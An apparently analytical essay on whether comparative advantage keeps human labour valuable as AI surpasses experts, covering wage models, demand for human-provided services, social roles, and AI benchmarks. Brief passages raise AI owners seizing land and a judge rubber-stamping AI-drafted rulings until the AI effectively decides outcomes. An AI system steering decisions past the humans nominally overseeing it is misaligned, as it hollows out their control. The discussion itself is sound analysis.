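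The reply also objects that human work would be worse as well as slower. Ten hours of human company may be a fair substitute for one hour of an AI's, but ten mediocre operations don't add up to a good one. Smith's doctor has this problem. Her appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI's, but a patient who needs one correct diagnosis can't put it together from five poor ones. A worse worker may waste materials too, or crash the delivery van. People would therefore have to look for work in which quantity can make up for quality and little can go wrong. (These costs arise only in trade with AI. People whom no AI would benefit from hiring could still work for each other, provided that they had land, energy and tools.)

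*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a firm that can hand an AI several neighbouring steps as one request, and it adds a reason why people may lose even the work at which they have the advantage. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, in which they count only the worker's time. For each attempt by the AI, the worker spends time giving instructions and checking the result, and the worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds.

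| | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt | AI success rate | Average cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, the worker does steps 1 and 2, the AI does step 3, and the total cost is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. The firm can instead have the AI do all three steps and the worker check only the end result, at a cost of 4 per attempt. The whole chain succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, of the time, so it takes 3.9 attempts on average and costs 15.6. The firm therefore gives step 2 to the AI, even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time and the worker does it much more cheaply. Giving that step to the worker would break the chain and bring back the cost of step 1.

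Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the human advantage at the middle step, if the neighbouring steps suit AI well enough. Their example assumes extra attempts are free, as they are for a firm with a flat-rate subscription. If computing were as scarce as Smith hopes, making nearly four attempts at every job would be expensive, and the worker would keep step 2 more often.

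Records of how people use AI fit the model. The steps people give to AI come in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. For most occupations the order of the steps is a language model's estimate, but the pattern also appears in business processes whose order practitioners wrote down.

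None of this contradicts Ricardo's theorem. If the three steps count as one task, the AI has the comparative advantage in it. But the theorem doesn't determine what counts as one task, so people won't necessarily keep the individual steps at which they have the advantage.

### What happens to wages as computing grows

Ricardo's argument doesn't imply that AI will specialise and leave whole occupations to people, as Restrepo explains. If AI in the example did only research, research would grow along with computing while care stayed limited to what people could supply. Eventually another unit of care would be worth more than 5 units of research, and it would then make sense to use AI for care as well. Similarly, in trade between a very large country and a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

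Once AI does some of both kinds of work, a unit of care costs 5 units of research and the person earns 10 an hour. She is then at the very top of the range in which both sides gain, and she can't get any higher. With Q AI-hours and H hours of human labour, total output measured in research is

Y = 100Q + 10H,

which is a version of the formula for Restrepo's simplest economy.

| AI-hours per hour of human labour | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
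|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100,010 | 10 | 0.01% |

As computing grows, the wage stays the same and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of computers. In this version of the model, each AI-hour always adds the same amount of output, so AI's opportunity cost doesn't keep rising as Smith claims.

In Restrepo's full model, which has many skills and tasks, a worker's long-run wage depends on how much computing it would take to replace her at the most computing-intensive task she can do. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, which doesn't have to. AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only because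 it pays too little to be worth the computing. If wages there rose above the cost of automation, firms would automate it.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth what they earn now. If their old output were worth more than their present pay, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that is already efficient. So they must earn at least as much now as they did before AGI.

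This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It covers total wages, so particular workers can lose a great deal. The economy that Restrepo uses for comparison has no computing at all, whereas today's wages already depend on computers and other machines. And the people in the zone need nothing except their own labour. If they also needed farmland, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then breaks down. He thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. (He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

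Wages may be much higher before they reach this limit. If no AI can do care, its price can rise far above 5 units of research as everything else becomes abundant, and carers become rich. When AI learns to provide care, the price falls to 5 and carers' wages fall too. In Restrepo's model, the change is gradual if computing is scarce, because firms automate each task only when they can afford the computing. It is sudden if computing is plentiful and only the software was missing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also find that wages can collapse when machines take over the last tasks. Good wages during the transition are therefore weak evidence of good wages afterwards.

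Better technology could raise wages again. In Korinek and Suh's model this happens once AI automates research, although they expect fixed resources to slow growth eventually. Restrepo's formulas imply the same if some computing goes to science. If computing grew by 20% a year and new ideas were moderately hard to find (β = 2 in his notation), technology would improve by 10% a year and output would grow by 30%. Production workers' wages would grow by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, but labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

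In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation. This is mostly arithmetic, because if machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners collect most of the income, just as people outside Italy together earn more than Italians do. A group's small share of total income doesn't mean that its members are poor.

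Bara shows that the result changes if machines can never do some essential task. Catalini and colleagues reject Restrepo's conclusion that "we won't be missed" because they expect unchecked AI work to damage the economy. Their objection applies only if people remain useful as checkers. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all the work without human guidance, so their disagreement with him is more about what AI will be able to do than about comparative advantage.

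### Horses, land and energy

The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, as Smith acknowledges, but their stables took up urban land and their care took up people's time. When motor vehicles arrived, that land and time had more profitable uses, and even a horse's most valuable work was worth less than the cost of keeping the horse.

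Albrecht thinks people are in a much better position. Demand for human labour would disappear only if none of the money anyone spent paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. He imagines that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that people spend the other 15% on things in which human labour makes up at least 30% of the value. Labour would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. If it receives about 60% now, the economy would have to grow roughly thirteenfold for 4.5% to match today's total pay. Such growth isn't impossible with advanced AI, but the 15% is an assumption about how much people will still want other people's services.

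Albrecht also reports that American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, and those that buy the least pay 55%. This is good evidence that past software didn't drive workers out. But that software could never do a whole job. The number of horses also kept growing through eighty years of railways, and demand for them collapsed only when a machine could do the rest of their work.

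For people, the equivalent of a horse's keep is a subsistence wage. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that AGI could push wages below it. If developers add AI workers faster than the economy can add factories, equipment and land, each worker, human or artificial, has less to work with and produces less. In a standard model, the wage is proportional to

(K/N)ˢ,

where N is the number of workers, including AIs, K is the supply of the other inputs and s is their share of income. Suppose that N grows a thousandfold. If K includes all equipment and buildings, s is about 0.4, and if none of it grows, wages fall by a factor of 16. If the economy can build everything except land, and land's share is 0.1, wages only halve. Better technology could make up for a halving fairly easily, but a sixteenfold fall would be much harder to reverse, so a lot depends on how fast robots and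 factories can multiply.

Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines would not harm workers, as Paul Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills*. By 1821 he had decided that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Comparative advantage does not rule out such harm, because a country can gain from a new machine while its workers lose.

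Krugman was fairly sceptical in June 2026 that AI would do workers much harm, but he took a darker view later that year in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* A typical large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once running. At the American average of $700,000 of capital per worker, the same money would equip more than 10,000 workers elsewhere. He estimates that if the data centre spending planned up to 2032 takes capital from other investments, those investments will employ about ten million fewer people. He expects this to lower wages rather than leave ten million people unemployed. The estimate is rough and leaves out any jobs that cheaper AI creates in other industries. But AI can compete with workers for resources in this way even if it isn't better than people at anything.

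Energy and land could matter more in the long run. Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He mentions that farm businesses already use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy AI may use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that this is a prediction about politics, while the original argument was supposed to follow from economics.

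Suppose the land that feeds the person in the example could instead power one AI-hour for every hour she works. The AI-hour would produce 100 units of research, while she earns at most 10 units an hour. If she rents the land, a data centre can easily outbid her. If she owns it, she can sell it and live well without working. Her comparative advantage in care is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether she eats.

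Somebody strong enough could also take the land. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, points out that Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading, and does not show that trading is better than taking the other side's resources. Hiring the person gains the AI's owner at most 9 units of research an hour, at the lowest wage she would accept, while her land is worth 100. Countries and people usually trade because force is expensive and the law punishes theft. Whether that would restrain a much more capable AI, or the people who control it, is a question about how secure property would be.

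Comparative advantage is therefore a good answer to the claim that human work would add nothing, as long as handing over the work costs less than it saves. It doesn't guarantee people a good wage or a large share of income, and it gives them little influence. Workers today can bargain partly because, as Restrepo says, the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working. But in the example, with ten AI-hours for every hour of human labour, output would fall by only 1% if every worker went on strike.

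## Social roles that better performance does not fill

In Ricardo's argument, a unit of care is the same product whether a person or an AI provides it. The same is true under premise 3 of the five-premise argument, which is that the value of a task's result doesn't depend on who produced it. Critics reject this premise for at least some of what people do for each other, because they think the value or legal force of that work depends on who does it.

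The objection covers three situations. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that a machine secretly replaces the person and performs just as well. In the first, buyers prefer a human. If the pianist at a concert were secretly a robot, the audience would have heard the same music but wouldn't have got what it paid for. In the second, morality or law requires a human. If a machine secretly chose an army's targets, somebody would have broken a rule, but the attack would still have happened. In the third, which includes jurors, parents and elected representatives, a person holds the role only because others recognize them as holding it. If a machine secretly took a juror's place, the court would have no valid verdict, even if the machine had weighed the evidence better than the juror would have.

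### Why buyers may prefer a person

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people. Besides comparative advantage, he describes "preference limits", where people would rather have a human do the work, and "moral limits", where they think a human ought to do it. He gives three reasons for such preferences. People admire some things, such as the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, partly because a person made them. They enjoy watching others reach the edge of human ability, so a race between two robots would probably draw a smaller crowd than an Olympic final. Sometimes they want another person's empathy.

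Susskind is cautious about treating empathy as a limit on what machines can do. People who used to visit an accountant now file their taxes with software because they wanted a completed tax return, not the personal touch that many professionals have claimed clients need. Software can also recognise a feeling without having it. Empathy is a limit only where people want somebody to share the feeling, as a dying patient might, and only as long as machines feel nothing.

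Human chess has remained popular even though machines now play better than anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a strong player working with an engine could still beat an engine alone, but that advantage has gone. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating is 2,882, while the best engines are rated above 3,600. Humans and engines are rated on separate scales that aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, a 700-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of less than 2% under the Elo formula. Yet by the end of 2022, human chess was arguably more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972.

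Competitive chess players may not use a machine's moves during a game, even when those moves are better than their own. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone during a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE, the sport's governing body, banned him for six years and took away his title. But chess is unusual because spectators want to see which of two people wins, whereas a patient with a suspicious scan wants to know whether it's cancer. Audiences also concentrate on a few stars, so rather few players make a living from the game's popularity.

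Ordinary services are a better test. Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group (2026) points to jobs that employers could have automated long ago but that customers still prefer people to do. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives the example of Starbucks, which sells a standard product that machines can easily make. The company tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and now hires more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay, although the seats don't require baristas. This is also one company's account of its own strategy.

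Imas calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". It consists of goods and services whose value lies partly in a human's involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, as well as art and crafts. His evidence on what buyers pay comes from experiments. In work with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to one made with AI. Imas thinks bidders assume that anything an AI has made can be made again.

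In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described the comparison as one copy against 500. He also said that the number of copies made no difference to the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay. Either version suggests that people value human art differently than AI art. But both experiments measure what exclusivity adds, and exclusivity isn't why most patients want a nurse. Imas admits that economists lack the right data. He suggests asking customers what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks.

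Preferences for human work can also fade. Susskind thinks few people would still insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses became sufficiently better, and that some may even come to like the machine's work. Trammell notes that many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. A buyer who pays 10% more for human work today might not pay ten times as much, or accept a much worse result, when machines improve.

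### How large the market for human work could be

Imas bases his forecast on what happened to farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent more on manufactured goods and later on services. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. He expects AI to cause another shift, this time towards the relational sector. He claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even hold steady.

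Imas's relational sector is broad. It would include doctors who only delivered diagnoses and supported patients while machines did the rest, if patients would pay extra for a person in that role. The job would survive, but fewer doctors might be needed. If each patient took five minutes instead of half an hour, a sixth as many doctors could see the same patients, unless patients wanted to talk for longer. Imas also reports that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Many of them have jobs because no machine can yet do the physical work, so the figure doesn't show how many people customers would keep by choice.

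Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows both how human work could dominate spending and why he thinks it won't. In one version of his model, a person's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of goods that machines produce, L is the amount that only people can provide, such as concerts, and N is the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods can bring. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human ones. Human work therefore receives a share of spending equal to

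Le^(−L)/(Le^(−L) + Ke^(−K/N)).

The number of people limits L, so the table keeps it at 1 while machines produce more and more.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Human share if nobody invents new goods (N stays at 1) | Human share if inventions raise N in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% |

Without new inventions, people soon have all the machine-made goods they want and spend almost everything on each other's work. Machines then produce ten or a hundred times as much as before, but their output has almost no market value, so by that measure they wouldn't outproduce humanity. If inventions keep giving people new reasons to buy what machines make, the human share of market value shrinks towards zero, much as it does in Restrepo's economy.

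Trammell thinks history looks more like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and pay in that sector makes up less than 0.6%. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, because competitors kept inventing other drinks. Human work has resisted substitutes better than Coke has, but largely because nothing else could do what human minds and hands do. Once machines can, human work will be protected only by people's preference for having a human do it.

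Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, and that machine-made goods displaced artisans when most households were too poor to pay for craftsmanship. Rich households today spend relatively more on labour-intensive services, and he expects everyone to do the same as they get richer. Trammell answers in the comments on Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, but performers still receive almost nothing as a share of spending. What the rich bought in medieval England is a bad guide to what ordinary Americans buy now, because most of what Americans buy didn't exist then.

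Both men cite Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. But Hubmer also found that labour's share of income in the United States has fallen over recent decades as firms put machines to new uses. This supports Trammell's point that comparing rich and poor at one moment can't show what everyone will buy later.

Trammell adds that enjoying human work takes time. If machines offered far better entertainment, some people wouldn't spend an evening at a concert even if the ticket were free. Patel also argues that machines have no preference for human baristas, so an economy in which machines build more machines could grow without buying anything from people. If 80% of income went into building more machines, and people spent half of the rest on each other's services, those services would make up only 10% of all spending.

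The historical evidence favours Trammell's view of how large the human share is likely to be, although he calls it a central prediction that could go either way. Even a small share of spending would be enough for Imas to refute the claim that human work would add nothing, because human work adds something if some buyers want a human and will not accept a machine.

### How much resistance is a matter of principle

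Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied how much resistance to automation would remain if AI did the work better. They asked 2,357 American adults about a sample from 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining an AI that outperformed humans at the job and cost less. The second scenario is close to the premise that AI outperforms experts at every task, but it also assumes that AI costs less.

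In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley found that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with a better and cheaper version. About 12% remained off-limits however well the AI performed. Friis and Riley also asked how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks scored 2.17.

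The public neither supported automating the remaining 30% or so of occupations nor ruled it out on moral grounds. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) lists bakers, sports physicians and nuclear reactor operators among the occupations that left people ambivalent or opposed. About 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to help human workers, so most objections were to replacing workers rather than to the technology.

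The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the score for any single occupation is uncertain. The 12% is a share of occupations, not of jobs or pay. Participants didn't have to give up a cheaper service to keep a human, and they were not asked about their own jobs. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable with automation when it starts happening, so resistance could grow as well as fade.

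People's objections also depend on what they are asked. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), where higher ratings meant greater acceptability, participants rated hiring decisions without human review at 2.73, an AI robot caring for an elderly parent at 2.82 and spiritual guidance from AI at 3.03. Spiritual guidance was slightly more acceptable than automated hiring, even though clergy had the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey. Perhaps people object less to AI that others choose for themselves than to AI that makes decisions about them.

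*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from checking that others comply with moral rules. Among 302 participants, the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making decisions. In the decision group, 52% of participants gave reasons involving the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral situations, compared with 33% in the compliance group. Some of these reasons concern performance. Someone who objects that moral cases are too complex for a machine might drop the objection if the machine handled them better than people did.

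Susskind makes the same distinction in his discussion of moral limits. Some people think only humans can make moral judgments or bear responsibility for a decision. Others, such as the philosopher John Tasioulas, value the solidarity between a judge and a defendant who are both human. These reasons concern how a decision is made, not how good it is, so better performance by machines doesn't refute them. But if people want a human judge because humans can explain their decisions, that reason no longer applies once a machine can explain its decisions better.

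Susskind suspects that even people who prefer human judges for purely moral reasons would start to waver if the results differed enough. If, in every thousand trials, human judges convicted 50 innocent people and a machine convicted one, anyone who still insisted on human judges would have to accept 49 more wrongful convictions.

Surveys rarely put this choice to people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The statements don't mention how many civilians the weapons would kill. This is a sensible way to separate moral objections from worries about consequences, but agreement doesn't show whether people would still object if autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians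 than human soldiers do.

The law also reserves some decisions for people. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU, then loosened it in 2025. Governments can therefore weaken or remove legal protections quickly, and competition from countries with fewer rules would give them a reason to do so. A moral objection to automated decisions would remain, but it might no longer prevent them.

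### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the argument goes wrong in describing people as performers of tasks. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls challenging the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a 2023 conference. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations.

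Vallor accepts that the brain may be a kind of computer, but she objects to the word "superhuman", which she reserves for a being with human powers to a greater degree. Superman qualifies because he can fly but also loves, grieves and doubts. People don't call an aeroplane or a cheetah superhuman, though both are faster than any runner. On Bengio's definition, Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the Second World War, fell short of being superhuman only because it had just one task.

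Vallor is right that the word "superhuman" implies more than the evidence supports, but choosing a different word wouldn't change what the system could do. Aeroplanes aren't superhuman runners, yet they replaced messengers on foot. Similarly, a system with no inner life could outproduce humanity, or control what people do, without being superhuman in Vallor's sense. Her description of AI as mindless may also be wrong about future systems, and Bengio's question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks it must be right.

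Vallor's more useful point is that some human activities aren't tasks. She says that anyone who treats playing with their child as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. When a father plays with his daughter, much of the game's value is that he is the one playing with her, so nobody can judge the game without considering who played it. A system could therefore be better at every task without being better at this, because the game isn't a task. Replacing the father with a more skilful player, whether a robot or another person, wouldn't help.

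### Roles that exist because people recognise them

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explained how recognition can create a role. He imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps people out because it is too high to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones, but the line still keeps people out because the tribe and its neighbours treat it as a boundary that nobody may cross without permission. Searle called the line's role a "status function", a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

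Status functions follow the rule that X counts as Y in context C. Certain pieces of paper count as money in the United States, and certain people count as jurors in a particular trial. The status brings rights and duties, such as a juror's right to vote on the verdict and duty to hear the evidence. People needn't approve of the arrangement, as long as they go along with it. A forger's banknotes would still be forgeries even if they had stronger paper and sharper portraits than the mint's.

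Task performance alone doesn't give anyone such a status, and this was true long before AI. A retired judge in the public gallery may understand the evidence better than any juror, but she can't acquit the defendant. A pollster may know what a district's voters want better than their representative does, but he has no vote in parliament. A nanny may be better than a child's parents at feeding, teaching and comforting, but that doesn't give her the right to decide where the child lives. If a person doesn't acquire a role by outperforming its holder, a machine doesn't either.

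Performance can still be a reason to give someone a status. Surgeons and drivers must pass tests, but they have no right to operate or drive until an authority grants them a licence. In private life, recognition may follow performance without any authority taking part. A child raised by a nanny may come to treat the nanny as her mother, even if the law does not. An AI that spent more time with a child than her parents did might gain the same kind of recognition, but this would depend on how the child responded, not on how the AI compared with childcare experts.

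People can also extend recognition to things that aren't human, for reasons other than performance. Companies have long been able to own property and sue in court. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to act for it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, while a presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. A legislature could probably create AI jurors or judges if enough people accepted them, even if they performed worse than humans. It could also refuse to appoint a system that performed much better.

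Only some of the replies that weaken the case for human work apply to these roles. Fading preferences for human work would not be enough to displace people from them, since a jury's verdict would bind defendants even if they all preferred a machine's. It also doesn't matter that these roles account for little spending. Legislators earn a tiny part of national income, but their votes decide what the rest of the economy may do. A change in the law could give these roles to machines, because making law is one of the ways people grant and withdraw recognition, but a machine would then hold the role because people gave it that role.

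A more troubling reply is that people could keep every role while machines made the decisions. Suppose a judge signs 50 AI-drafted judgments a day and changes one a year. Only she can make them binding, and she can refuse to sign. But if she has no time to read them, or can no longer tell a good judgment from a bad one, the AI determines nearly every outcome. Searle's account explains why the judgments are legally hers, even if she has lost nearly all influence over their content. The AI would still need her signature, so its power would last only as long as she or a replacement kept signing.

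## What has happened where AI already matches or beats experts

No AI system yet outperforms the best experts at every task, so nobody can observe whether one would dominate the human enterprise. But AI already matches or beats experts at some tasks, and in a few fields it has done so for years. These fields show how much an advantage at individual tasks leads to larger results, such as software that people use or a shop that makes money.

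### How far the premise holds

AI comes closest to satisfying the premise in mathematics. Tier 4, the top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. In September 2026, a later model, Astra, solved 97.6% of a revised version of the tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same announcement, Astra scored much lower on GeneBench Pro, a science and health test (37.1%), and on AutomationBench, a test of professional work (41.4%). The percentages don't show how well a human expert would do, so these may simply be very hard tests.

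*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares AI with professionals directly. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. One task is to prepare a price quotation from a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. Experts from the same field compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons that it wins or ties.

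The best model when GDPval launched in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. GPT-5.5 has since scored 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its published results for Astra.

A score of 84.9% still falls short of task superiority. It includes ties, and GPT-5.5 did worse than the professional in the other 15.1% of comparisons. The professional is also one experienced person, not the best expert at the task.

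*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertising a tree-care company.

In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's for each project and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass. The best system scored 2.5% when the index launched in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

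| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Unit of work | one task | one freelance project |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 therefore matches the professional about 85% of the time on one test and 6% of the time on the other. The scoring rules can't explain much of this difference, because both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index and to the weakness of AI systems at work with images, video and sound.

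The second explanation has held up better. The Center for AI Safety later found that, within the Remote Labor Index, AI systems do no worse on projects that take people longer. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

A whole project also gives a system more ways to fail. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 14.8% contained inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. If a client needed all ten parts of a project, and GPT-5.5 did each part as reliably as it does GDPval tasks, it would complete 0.849¹⁰, or about 19%, of such projects.

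Better AI doesn't automatically make these failures easy to catch. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for older models agreed with the human reviewers'. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human reviewers' 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges can't yet do reliably.

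Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham note that each task comes with a single set of instructions and all the necessary material, so the AI never has to find out what the client really wants. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work, direct contact with clients, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores would mostly change what professionals do, so that they spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning and checking.

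The premise is therefore close to true for difficult mathematical problems with definite answers. On self-contained office tasks, AI usually matches an experienced professional, which is a lower standard, and on whole freelance projects it usually falls short. If AI fails to achieve some larger result, that may be only because it is still bad at one of the tasks involved.

### More code, but not more downloads

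Programming is one of the tasks AI does best. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise correspondingly. With a 180% increase in coding activity, each release took about twice as much coding as before.

Weak links are one possible reason. With an elasticity of ½, the earlier weak-links formula for output would give these numbers if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release and the rest went to work that hadn't sped up, such as design, testing and review. That share is believable, though it isn't a measurement. Some of the extra activity may also have been code of little value, in which case the coding itself improved by less than 180%.

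The missing downloads need a different explanation. If every developer releases more apps, more apps compete for the same hours of users' time. Faster testing and review would let developers release more software without giving users more time to try it.

But downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A company that writes a program for its own accounts department benefits even if nobody outside downloads it. Better software could also make users happier without leading them to download more.

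### Proofs and research papers

In mathematics, AI's success at tasks has led to results that matter in their own right. OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier, and OpenAI announced two results on the gaps between prime numbers along with Astra. A correct proof of an open problem is itself a contribution to mathematics. It needs no laboratory or customers, and other mathematicians can check it without trusting its author.

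AI agents have been less successful at AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the unpublished research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

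Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. The contrast with mathematics is still informative. With a famous open problem, the question is already defined and everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. In an open-ended study, researchers have to decide which experiments would be convincing and what the results mean, which takes more than good engineering.

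This failure can be read in two ways, depending on which tasks count as scientific. If choosing and interpreting experiments count, the agents were not yet superior at every task. If only the engineering counts, they may have been, but that was not enough for the research to succeed.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. A year later, Stanford researchers reported that their system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

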